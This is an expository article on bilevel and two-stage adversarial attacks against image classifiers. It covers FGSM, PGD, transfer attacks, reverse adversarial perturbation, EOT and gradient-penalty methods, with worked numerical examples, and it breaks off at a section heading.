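# Bilevel and two-stage adversarial attacks: optimising a perturbation around an already-perturbed input

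## How do single-step and iterative attacks find an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, and an adversarial attack is the procedure for finding one. In image recognition, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Most attacks search for a single perturbation. The attacker starts from a clean picture and follows the model's gradients until the model errs or the change reaches the allowed limit. In bilevel and two-stage attacks, the attacker optimises one perturbation while taking account of a second, which may be a worst-case disturbance of the attack itself, a learned starting point, or a correction that the defender adds to incoming images. These attacks have no single name in the literature. They build on two older methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM)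 and projected gradient descent (PGD).

### The attacker's problem

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a picture in the form of a long list of pixel values, and returns a label. Write y for the correct label. A loss function J(x, y) turns the model's output into one number, which is small when the model gives y a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing x, which means solving for a perturbation δ:

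maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on it. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change at once by up to 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, so the allowed inputs fill a box around x. Some papers limit the Euclidean (L2) length of δ instead. If all N values in a picture move by ε, the max norm is ε but the Euclidean length is ε√N, so budgets for different norms can't be compared by their numbers alone.

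An untargeted attack succeeds when the model returns any label other than y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model returns a particular label t chosen by the attacker. In both cases, J is the quantity that the attacker raises. It is the loss on y for an untargeted attack and minus the loss on t for a targeted one, so that a higher J means a more probable t. Some papers minimise an "attack loss" instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. The choice of goal affects how much a result proves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted ones, since a targeted success is also an untargeted success, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted attacks, since a model that resists those also resists targeted ones.

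### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, obtained FGSM by treating the loss near x as a straight slope. On that assumption J(x + δ, y) is roughly J(x, y) plus the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. The pixels no longer interact, so the best move for each is the full budget in whichever direction its gradient points:

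x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack needs one gradient computation. Its predicted gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This sum can grow with the number of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with 1,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.1, moving every input by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the output by 0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3. With random noise of the same size, the shifts from individual inputs mostly cancel, because about as many raise the output as lower it.

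For a linear classifier, no perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε raises the loss more than the FGSM step does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

### Several steps

Deep networks are not linear, and the slope at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the box. A picture with a single pixel is enough to show the trouble. Suppose that a model chooses between two labels and that its loss depends on the change δ as follows, with a budget of ε = 8:

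J(δ) = 0.80 − 0.02(δ − 3)²

With two labels and cross-entropy, the model misclassifies the input once the loss J exceeds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because the correct label's probability is then below one half. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.62 and the model is right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.54. The slope there is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, well past the peak at δ = 3. At δ = 8 the loss is 0.30 and the correct label has a probability of 0.74, so the attack has made the model more confident in the right answer.

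An iterative attack moves δ by 1 at a time and recomputes the slope after each move. The loss rises to 0.72, then 0.78, then 0.80 at δ = 3, where the slope is zero and the attack stops moving. The model is wrong from the first step onwards.

Step size still matters. With steps of 2, an iterative attack would move to δ = 2, then 4, then back to 2, stepping over the peak each time and reaching a loss of 0.78 at both points. If the budget were only 2, FGSM would reach the best allowed point in one step, because a single step does worse only when the loss changes direction within the budget.

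The iterative version came from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Their basic iterative method, which later papers call I-FGSM, moved each pixel by 1 out of 255 per step and clipped the result back into the box every time. PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a random start. The attack picks x₀ at random inside the box and then repeats:

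xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. For the max norm, Π clips each pixel to the range from x − ε to x + ε, and then to the range of valid pixel values. The first range stays centred on the clean input x. If it moved with xₜ, many small steps could carry the image much further than ε from x.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the box, because a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. More searching still strengthened the attack, lowering the accuracy of their model for handwritten digits (the MNIST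 dataset) from 93.2% with 40 steps from one start to 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step on a small network for pictures of clothing.

### Attacking a model without its gradients

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Often the attacker has neither and must use a black-box attack. Some black-box attacks query the model and use the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate model without querying the target, then submits the finished image to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake.

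An iterative attack can therefore search better than a single-step attack but work less well against other models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) and the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern, and the table gives their success rates. Both used ImageNet-type photographs, a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks.

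| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate), Dong and colleagues | Inception v4 (target) | ResNet-50 (surrogate), Wang and colleagues | VGG-16 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 99.9% | 57.9% |

Dong and colleagues explain the first two rows by analogy with training. Finding an adversarial example is like fitting a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data. FGSM underfits because it assumes the loss is linear, which is too crude to fool even the surrogate reliably. I-FGSM overfits. Two networks that learn the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, and the surrogate may have small regions of error that no other model shares. Because I-FGSM greedily increases the surrogate's loss, it can end in one of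 these regions, where the surrogate's loss is very high but the target is unaffected. In their experiments, success against unseen models fell gradually as the number of I-FGSM steps rose from one to ten.

An iterative attack with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same size, and steps along the sign of that sum rather than following only the latest gradient. This makes the direction change less from step to step, and the adversarial examples transfer better to other models while remaining as effective against the surrogate.

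Overfitting plausibly explains these numbers, but they do not rule out other causes. Dong and colleagues mention that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a greater Euclidean length, which may help transfer on its own. FGSM has the same advantage because it changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while an iterative attack whose steps partly cancel does not. Iterative attacks also do not always transfer worse. PGD transferred slightly better than FGSM when Mądry and colleagues attacked a robustly trained model through a separately trained copy of it. The target's accuracy was 64.2% on the PGD examples and 67.0% on the FGSM examples.

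### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two often do not add up to 100%.

One reason is that papers calculate success rates over different sets of images. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example that the target misclassifies. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The gap between the resulting rates can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robustly trained model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. The attack's success rate is 54.2% if every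 misclassified image counts, and about 47.5% if only initially correct ones do (assuming that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one). The difference is greatest for models with mediocre clean accuracy. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, FGSM and I-FGSM score 40.0% and 39.7% against an adversarially trained target, but much of that probably comes from images that the target misclassifies even without an attack.

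Attack success and model accuracy diverge further in targeted attacks, because a wrong label other than t lowers accuracy even though the attack has failed.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. The same CIFAR-10 model, at the same budget of 8/255, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 45.8% under 20-step PGD and about 86% against examples transferred from a normally trained copy. Each figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst perturbation within that budget, and the transfer figure is by far the loosest.

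Mamede and colleagues show how loose such ceilings can be. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, attacked each one, and tested the resulting examples on all the others. Examples made on a single surrogate with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, fooled a target 7.21% of the time on average. A second attack method reached 19.52%. They then counted an attack on an image as successful if any example from either method and any eligible surrogate fooled the target. The success rate rose to 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. An attacker with one try per image and no access to the target's outputs could not count on matching this rate, because they would not know which example would work. Still, a target may resist one surrogate's examples without being robust.

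### The defender's two-level problem

The most widely used defence puts attacks inside training. In adversarial training the defender generates adversarial examples against the current model at each training step and updates the weights to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation over the weights θ of a maximisation over perturbations, with J as the ordinary loss on the correct label:

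minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of max { J(θ; x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The defender runs a short PGD attack on each batch of images (seven steps of size 2 for the CIFAR-10 model), holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Under smoothness conditions, Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the inner maximum for the outer minimisation. Real networks don't meet these conditions and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss still fell steadily. Training with FGSM instead of PGD takes much less computation, but can leave the model vulnerable to iterative attacks.

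Adversarial training is the two-level problem that most people in the field think of first. The defender chooses the model's weights on the outer level, and the attacker chooses a single perturbation on the inner level. In a bilevel attack, the weights stay fixed and both levels are part of the attack. To score a choice of the outer variable, the attacker must first solve, or at least approximate, an inner optimisation that depends on it.

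## What does it mean to optimise around an already-perturbed input?

The inner optimisation of a bilevel attack usually produces a second perturbation, and attacks differ in what becomes of it.

### Disturbance, starting point or correction

Suppose the second perturbation, n, is temporary. The attacker wants a main perturbation δ that still works after a small further change, so they look for the n that weakens the attack most, use it to decide how to improve δ, and then discard it. The target model receives only x + δ.

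Optimising around an already-perturbed input means starting an iterative attack from x + s, where x is the clean image and s is a starting perturbation, rather than from x itself or a random point. The attacker then submits x + φ(s), where φ(s) is the attack's final perturbation. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, learn s by running a short inner attack from x + s, computing the loss of the resulting image on a second model (or on a randomised version of the surrogate), and adjusting s to raise that loss. Their attack is bilevel because the loss for each s can be computed only after the inner attack has run. An attack that computes s once and never revises it has two stages but isn't bilevel.

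The starting point can matter only because iterative attacks search imperfectly. If PGD always found the highest loss in the box, it would reach the same loss from every s. A starting perturbation also doesn't give the attacker a larger budget, since the projection stays centred on the clean image.

The defender adds a correction, c, to each incoming image before classifying it. The correction depends on the image, so the attacker has to maximise J(x + δ + c(x + δ), y) and can't treat c as a constant. The defender doesn't know the correct label, y, so they can't choose c by minimising J and have to optimise another objective instead.

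| Second perturbation | Who chooses it | What the attacker submits | What the model classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disturbance n | Attacker | x + δ | x + δ |
| Starting perturbation s | Attacker | x + φ(s) | x + φ(s) |
| Correction c | Defender | x + δ | x + δ + c(x + δ) |

### Reverse adversarial perturbation

In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) use the temporary disturbance as the basis of reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), a method designed to improve transfer. They attribute the overfitting that Dong and colleagues described to narrow peaks in the surrogate's loss. A target model with slightly different weights has its peaks in slightly different places, so an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a much lower loss on the target. When the peak is broad, a shift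 of the same size reduces the loss much less.

RAP therefore scores each δ by the lowest loss in its neighbourhood:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the minimum over ‖n‖∞ ≤ ε_n of J(x + δ + n, y)

The inner minimum is the worst-neighbour loss of δ. Qin and colleagues write the same problem with an attack loss that the attacker minimises and n maximises. They call n "reverse" because it works against the attack. The radius ε_n sets the size of the neighbourhood and is separate from the budget ε. The point x + δ + n can lie as far as ε + ε_n from the clean image, but this doesn't violate the budget because the attacker submits only x + δ.

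The target's loss at x + δ can't be lower than the worst-neighbour loss if it equals the surrogate's loss at some point no more than ε_n away in any pixel, because the search for the worst neighbour includes that point. A target whose loss surface was a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's would meet this condition. Real models' loss surfaces also differ in shape, so the argument gives a reason to try RAP but doesn't prove that its attacks transfer.

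### A broad peak against a narrow one

An input with one adjustable number, z, shows how the two objectives can disagree. The clean input is at z = 0, the attacker may choose any z between −1.5 and 1.5, and the surrogate's loss is

J(z) = max( 10 − 20|z − 1|, 8 − 2|z + 1| )

This function has a narrow peak of height 10 at z = 1 and a broad peak of height 8 at z = −1. A plain attack that finds the maximum returns z = 1. Suppose n can then move z by up to 0.25 in either direction. Around the narrow peak, the loss falls by 20 per unit of distance, so the lowest loss within that range is 10 − 20 × 0.25 = 5. Around the broad peak, it falls by only 2 per unit, so the lowest loss is 7.5. This is higher than the lowest loss around any other z, so the bilevel optimum is z = −1.

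Suppose that the target's loss is J(z − 0.3), the same curve shifted to the right by 0.3.

| Choice of z | Surrogate's loss | Worst neighbour on the surrogate | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain optimum) | 10 | 5 | 4.6 |
| −1 (bilevel optimum) | 8 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

If both models misclassify an input whenever its loss exceeds 7, they both classify the clean input correctly. Both attacks fool the surrogate, but only the bilevel attack fools the target. The target's losses are slightly lower than the worst-neighbour losses because the shift of 0.3 is larger than the radius of 0.25.

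Which peak is better depends on how different the models are. For a shift of size d (up to 0.25), the narrow peak gives the target a loss of 10 − 20d and the broad peak gives it 8 − 2d. The narrow peak is still better when d is below 1/9 (about 0.11), so an attacker whose surrogate is very close to the target does worse by choosing the flatter, lower peak. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) treats this trade-off between height and flatness as a significant challenge for flatness-based attacks, since an example in a flat region of low loss may be too weak to fool any model.

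The example compares the best points under two objectives but doesn't consider how an attack would reach them. A plain gradient attack that starts at z = 0 and takes small steps would climb the broad peak anyway, because the loss at z = 0 rises to the left. From a random start, it would end on the narrow peak about a quarter of the time. RAP can also miss the broad peak, because the worst-neighbour loss has a small local maximum at z = 1 (5, compared with 4.8 at both 0.99 and 1.01). A RAP attack that starts close enough to the narrow peak can therefore stay on it.

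### The algorithm

RAP alternates between the two perturbations. Each outer step goes as follows:

1. Set n to zero.
2. Take T small steps that lower the surrogate's loss, each one n ← n − (ε_n/T) · sign(∇J(x + δ + n, y)).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ + n, holding n fixed.
4. Move δ by the outer step size α along the sign of that gradient.
5. Project x + δ back into the box around the clean image.
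6. Discard n.

The inner loop needs no projection to keep n within its limit, because T steps of size ε_n/T can't add up to more than ε_n. In step 4, the attacker applies the update to x + δ, although the gradient comes from x + δ + n. The attacker can use the update rule from any other iterative attack, such as I-FGSM with momentum.

Step 3 treats n as fixed, although a different δ would have led to a different n. This is harmless if n solves the inner problem exactly, under the same kind of smoothness conditions that adversarial training relies on. If n is at its limit at a given pixel, a tiny change in δ will normally leave it there. If n is strictly inside its limits, the loss is at a minimum for that pixel, so a tiny change in n has no first-order effect on the loss. In both cases, the response of n adds nothing to the slope. This is Danskin's theorem again, with n in place of the attack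 in adversarial training. Eight steps on a deep network give only an approximate minimum, so the theorem does not strictly justify this method, just as it does not strictly justify adversarial training.

### The late start and the cost

In preliminary experiments, Qin and colleagues found that RAP did slightly worse than the attack it was built on in the first iterations, but overtook it later. They suggest that early in the attack, δ barely fools even the surrogate, so there is little point in making it resistant to disturbance. Their late-start version runs the ordinary attack for 100 steps before adding the inner loop. When they varied the starting step from 0 to 200, targeted success in most cases rose as the start moved later, then levelled off after about step 100.

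A late start could trap RAP at a narrow peak. In the one-number example, if the ordinary attack has already reached the narrow peak at z = 1, RAP begins at a local maximum of its own objective and, with small steps, stays there. This may seldom happen in practice, because real images have many thousands of directions in which to leave a peak, and later starts helped in most of the experiments.

The late start also saves computation. The main experiments use 400 outer steps, and in most of them ε_n is 16/255 with inner steps of 2/255, which makes T = 8. An outer step with RAP then needs nine gradients, eight for n and one for δ. The total is

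- 400 gradients for the base attack,
- 400 × 9 = 3,600 for RAP from the beginning,
- 100 + 300 × 9 = 2,800 for RAP with a start at step 100.

The late-start version therefore takes seven times as much computation as the attack it extends. The inner steps must also run one after another, since each needs the result of the last. For two of the untargeted attacks, Qin and colleagues use ε_n = 12/255, so T is 6 and the total is about 2,200 gradient computations. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared their own attack with RAP using ten inner steps, which brings RAP's total to about 3,400.

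Qin and colleagues reply that the attacker does all this work offline, on their own copy of the surrogate, and that success against the target matters much more than time. That is reasonable for someone attacking a few chosen images, but it doesn't show whether the second perturbation causes an improvement, because an attacker could use 2,800 gradients in other ways.

### A neighbourhood that contains the clean image

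In the one-number example, the inner radius is a sixth of the budget, but in most of RAP's experiments both are 16/255. When ε_n equals ε, n can be −δ, which turns x + δ back into the clean image x. The neighbourhood of every adversarial example the attack could submit therefore contains the clean image, so no δ can have a worst-neighbour loss above the loss on the clean image. If the surrogate classifies the clean image correctly, the attack can't find a neighbourhood of this size in which every image is misclassified.

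So Qin and colleagues' settings put their stated aim, taken literally, out of reach: they cannot find an adversarial example whose neighbours all do about as well as it does. The attack can still be useful. Its inner loop takes only eight steps and may stop well short of the true minimum. RAP can also be described more modestly, as computing each update at a point where n has partly undone the attack and so improving δ against that particular weakening.

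Their parameter tests fit this modest description better. For targeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success generally rose as ε_n increased from 2/255 to 20/255, with smaller gains at the upper end for some targets. The largest of these neighbourhoods extends beyond the attack's budget. If success had depended on finding a region where every input is misclassified, we would expect such large values to reduce it.

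The direct evidence that RAP finds flatter regions is a plot of how the surrogate's loss changes around finished adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues moved the examples along 20 random directions, and the average change in loss was smaller for those made with RAP. This is a mild test because the effects of random noise mostly cancel. The loss may barely change along 20 random directions and still fall steeply along the worst direction, which is the one the objective concerns.

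### The first-order form and sharpness-aware minimisation

For a small ε_n, the inner problem has an approximate solution that needs no loop. Write g for the gradient of J at x + δ. Near that point the loss is roughly a straight slope:

J(x + δ + n) ≈ J(x + δ) + the sum over pixels of nᵢgᵢ

The attacker wants the lowest value of this sum when no nᵢ exceeds ε_n in size. As in FGSM, the pixels don't interact, but now the best choice for each is a full step against its gradient, nᵢ = −ε_n · sign(gᵢ). Each pixel then lowers the loss by ε_n|gᵢ|. The bilevel problem becomes

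maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the value of J(x + δ) − ε_n · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. In this form, RAP seeks a high loss and subtracts a penalty for steepness. The one-number example agrees exactly, because its peaks have straight sides. Just beside the narrow peak the formula gives 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5, and just beside the broad one it gives 8 − 0.25 × 2 = 7.5.

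The norm in the penalty depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. If the Euclidean length of n were bounded, the penalty would be ε_n times the Euclidean length of g. Ge and colleagues use a Euclidean gradient penalty of this kind instead of an inner search.

Maximising the penalised loss directly would require second derivatives, because the penalty already contains a gradient. The gradient of the penalised loss is g − ε_n H · sign(g), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. RAP approximates this without computing H. It takes the gradient at the displaced point x + δ − ε_n · sign(g), which is also g − ε_n H · sign(g), up to terms that are negligible when ε_n is small. Computing the gradient at this weakened version of the attack helps because its difference from g reflects how the steepness changes between the two points.

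The first-order formula fails at the top of a smooth peak, where the gradient is zero. If the loss at distance d from the peak is 10 − 80d², the worst neighbour within a radius of 0.25 has a loss of 5, but the formula predicts no drop. The formula may also be poor at a radius of 16/255, because a deep network's loss can bend many times over that distance. Qin and colleagues found that, with ε_n fixed, taking more and smaller inner steps gave higher targeted success. This suggests that a single step against the gradient often misses the worst neighbours.

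The same construction had already appeared in model training. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted trained networks to do well on new data. Instead of looking for weights w with a low training loss, they looked for weights whose whole neighbourhood had a low training loss:

minimise over w the maximum over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of the training loss at w + e

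Sharpness-aware minimisation poses the same problem as RAP, but with weights in place of pixels and the signs reversed. It uses the first-order formula to find the weight perturbation e, computes a second gradient at w + e, applies that gradient to the weights w, and discards e. Each update needs two gradients, compared with nine for RAP. Foret and colleagues usually limited the Euclidean length of e. The method lowered one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

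They also proved that, under technical conditions and with high probability, the average loss on new data is at most the worst neighbouring training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. This theorem doesn't directly cover transfer, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the new data, because it assumes many training examples drawn independently from the same source as the new data. An attacker often has one surrogate, chosen because it was available. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical result for attacks, in which flatness on the surrogates improves transfer provided that the attacker also controls how far the surrogates differ from the target.

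Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, explicitly apply sharpness-aware minimisation to images. They take an inner step of size r that weakens the attack, then an outer step of size α that strengthens it from the new position. Unlike RAP, their method keeps both steps, so the inner perturbation affects the final image. A pixel moves by α − r if its gradient has the same sign at both positions, and by α + r if the sign has flipped, because the two steps then point the same way. They also clip the weakened image to the budget, which RAP does not do.

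### No higher loss on the same model

On the model whose gradients the attacker uses, a perfectly solved RAP can't beat a perfectly solved plain attack. For every δ in the box,

min over n of J(x + δ + n) ≤ J(x + δ) ≤ max over δ′ of J(x + δ′)

The first inequality holds because n = 0 is one of the attacker's options, so the minimum can't be higher than the loss without the disturbance. The second holds because δ is one of the candidates for δ′. Both hold for the δ that RAP would choose, and in the one-number example they are 7.5 ≤ 8 ≤ 10. The same reasoning applies to errors. RAP and the plain attack submit images from the same box, so a complete search of that box would find every error that RAP can find.

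Any real advantage must then come from somewhere else, possibly from transfer. Qin and colleagues report that adding RAP to I-FGSM raised its average untargeted success on other models by 9.6 percentage points.

A defence may also alter the image. If the defender's correction changes no pixel by more than ε_n, the corrected image is one of the neighbours that RAP considers, so its loss on the same model can't be lower than the worst-neighbour loss. RAP is therefore a cautious way to plan for a correction, since it allows for a defender who knows the right label. But the guarantee is weak when ε_n equals ε, because the worst-neighbour loss is then no higher than the loss on the clean image.

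The remaining possibility is that RAP searches better. Gradients taken at displaced points may move δ past a minor peak where PGD would have stopped. RAP could then reach a higher loss than PGD on the same model without contradicting the inequality, which compares exact solutions. More steps or more random starts might have the same effect, so an experiment without them can't show that the inner minimisation was the cause.

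### Bilevel or minimax?

Qin and colleagues call RAP a "min-max bi-level optimization problem", and Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) also call it bilevel in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. Liu and colleagues place it in a "single-level minimax framework" and use "bilevel" only for attacks like their own. The groups disagree mostly about how strict the definition of "bilevel" should be.

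The two levels of a bilevel problem may have different objectives. In the special case of a minimax problem, they share one objective, which the inner level lowers and the outer level raises. RAP in its basic form is therefore both bilevel and minimax, and Liu and colleagues' label emphasises the single objective. Their own attack has two objectives, as the inner level optimises the surrogate's loss, with temporary changes to the surrogate's weights, while the outer level scores the result on another model. An attack on a defender's correction also has two objectives, since the defender can't minimise J without knowing y.

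Whether RAP is minimax or bilevel in the strict sense depends on the attack it is combined with. Many transfer attacks apply a transformation G, such as random resizing and padding, to the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. When Qin and colleagues combine RAP with such an attack, they apply G only in the outer problem. The inner loop finds the n that most lowers J(x + δ + n), and the outer update then raises J(G(x + δ + n)). Because resizing or padding makes these objectives differ, the problem is bilevel in the strict sense. With no transformation, or with momentum alone, the two objectives are the same and the problem is minimax.

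Because of this difference, the n that does most harm to the untransformed image need not do most harm to the transformed one, so the outer score may be higher than the true worst case for the transformed image. The argument for holding n fixed in step 3 also fails. It relied on the transformed image's loss being at a minimum in every pixel where n was strictly inside its limits, but n minimises the untransformed image's loss. A complete gradient would include an extra term for how n changes with δ. RAP omits this term, while Liu and colleagues approximate the corresponding term for their starting perturbation by solving a system of linear equations. Differentiating through RAP's inner loop wouldn't recover the missing term, because the loop uses only the signs of gradients, and a tiny change in δ almost always leaves those signs, and therefore n, unchanged.

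## Must the inner perturbation be the worst case, or will an average or a gradient penalty do?

RAP uses most of its computation to find the neighbour that weakens the attack most. Later attacks also examine the neighbourhood of x + δ, but replace the search with an average over random neighbours, a gradient penalty, or some mixture. These replacements usually take less computation, and they optimise different objectives.

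### An average over random changes

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) scores each δ by how well it does on average after a random change T, such as a small rotation, a resizing or added noise:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average of J(T(x + δ), y) over random T

Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker draws a few random transformations T at each step, computes a gradient for each, and moves δ along their mean. The attacker fixes the distribution of T in advance, so scoring δ needs no inner optimisation and EOT isn't a bilevel attack. Transfer attacks that randomly resize and pad the image before computing each gradient are a form of EOT with one draw per step.

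When T adds noise drawn evenly from −r to r at each pixel, EOT averages the loss over the same neighbours that RAP with radius r searches for the worst case. In the one-number example, the narrow peak has height 10 and slope 20, and the broad peak has height 8 and slope 2. With r = 0.25, a random neighbour lies 0.125 from the peak on average, so the average loss is 10 − 20 × 0.125 = 7.5 around the narrow peak and 8 − 2 × 0.125 = 7.75 around the broad one. The broad peak scores higher under both rules, but by 2.5 for the worst neighbour and only 0.25 for the average. With r = 0.2, the average loss is higher around the narrow peak (8 against 7.8), while the loss at the worst neighbour is still higher around the broad one (7.6 against 6).

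The gap is far larger for images. Suppose the loss is linear near x + δ, with a gradient of size a at each of N pixel values. The worst neighbour lowers the loss by rNa. In a random neighbour, most of the changes cancel, and the loss typically moves by about ra√(N/3), up as often as down. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has N = 268,203 values, so the worst drop is about 900 times the typical random change. The ratio is smaller when a few pixels account for most of the gradient.

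On a straight slope, the average over all the neighbours equals the loss at the centre, so EOT with noise doesn't penalise steepness at all. It responds to curvature. For small r, the average is approximately

J(x + δ) + (r²/6) · tr H

where tr H, the trace of the Hessian matrix H, is the sum of the second derivatives for each pixel taken alone. At a peak this sum is negative, and it is more negative the sharper the peak. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) proposes an attack objective that deals with curvature directly, on the grounds that RAP and the gradient penalty described below regularise only the first-order behaviour of the loss.

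The best rule for the attacker depends on what n represents. If n is camera noise, the average is close to what the attacker cares about, though the attack can still fail on some neighbours when the average is good. If a defender chooses n, the worst case is the safer guide. In transfer, n represents the difference between the surrogate and the target, which is neither drawn at random from a known distribution nor chosen to defeat this particular attack, so the choice between the two rules has to be made by experiment.

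### A penalty on the gradient

Ge and colleagues call their attack Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN). It starts from the objective

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the value of J(x + δ) − λ · max over n of ‖∇J(x + δ + n)‖₂

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and n ranges over a neighbourhood of x + δ. Taking the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood, rather than the gradient at x + δ itself, means that the penalty still applies at the top of a smooth peak, where the first-order form of RAP breaks down.

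PGN's stated objective penalises the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood, but finding it would need another inner search. The algorithm instead draws a random neighbour x′ and uses it in both the loss and the gradient penalty, so the attacker raises J(x′) − λ‖∇J(x′)‖₂.

As with the first-order form of RAP, the gradient of this objective involves second derivatives. Write g′ for the gradient at x′ and u for g′ divided by its Euclidean length. The gradient of the penalised loss is g′ − λHu. The full matrix H would have about 72 billion entries for the image above, but the attacker needs only the product Hu, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves along u. A second gradient supplies it:

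1. Compute g′ at x′.
2. Step back a short distance α, to x′ − αu, and compute the gradient g* there.
3. Since g* ≈ g′ − αHu, estimate Hu as (g′ − g*)/α.
4. Substitute this estimate, which gives g′ − λHu ≈ (1 − b)g′ + b·g*, with b = λ/α.

PGN replaces the second derivatives with a weighted average of two ordinary gradients, where b is the weight on the gradient from the weakened position. At b = 0, the penalty disappears and PGN becomes EOT with noise. At b = 1, PGN uses only the gradient from the weakened position, as sharpness-aware minimisation does. When Ge and colleagues varied b, success on other models rose until b = 0.5 and then fell, so the penalty seems to help beyond plain averaging.

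They also timed the two-gradient estimate by adding the penalty to I-FGSM, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Without the penalty, attacking 1,000 images took 52 seconds, and average success on four other models was 30%. Computing the penalty with second derivatives raised success to 40% but took 470 seconds. The estimate reached 39% in 96 seconds, nearly five times as fast, and needed no more memory than the plain attack.

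The full attack averages over 20 random neighbours per step and computes two gradients for each. This makes 40 gradients per step and 400 over ten steps, compared with about 3,400 for RAP as the same researchers ran it. The 20 neighbours don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough memory can process them together, whereas RAP's inner steps must run one after another.

The derivation assumes that x′ is close to x + δ, but the best radius for attacks on normally trained models was three times the budget, or 48/255. Most neighbours at that radius lie outside the box of images that the attacker may submit. At such distances, PGN is better described as smoothing the loss over a wide area than as measuring the local slope around the finished example.

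The other detail is the size of the step back. The printed algorithm divides g′ by the sum of its absolute values and multiplies the result by a step size of 1.6/255. If the code did exactly this, the sizes of the changes to all 268,203 values would add up to only 1.6/255, g* would be almost identical to g′, and b could hardly matter. But b did matter in the experiments, so the step was presumably longer, perhaps because the code divides by the average absolute value. It is worth checking the code for this before reimplementing PGN.

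### Similar losses, different gradients

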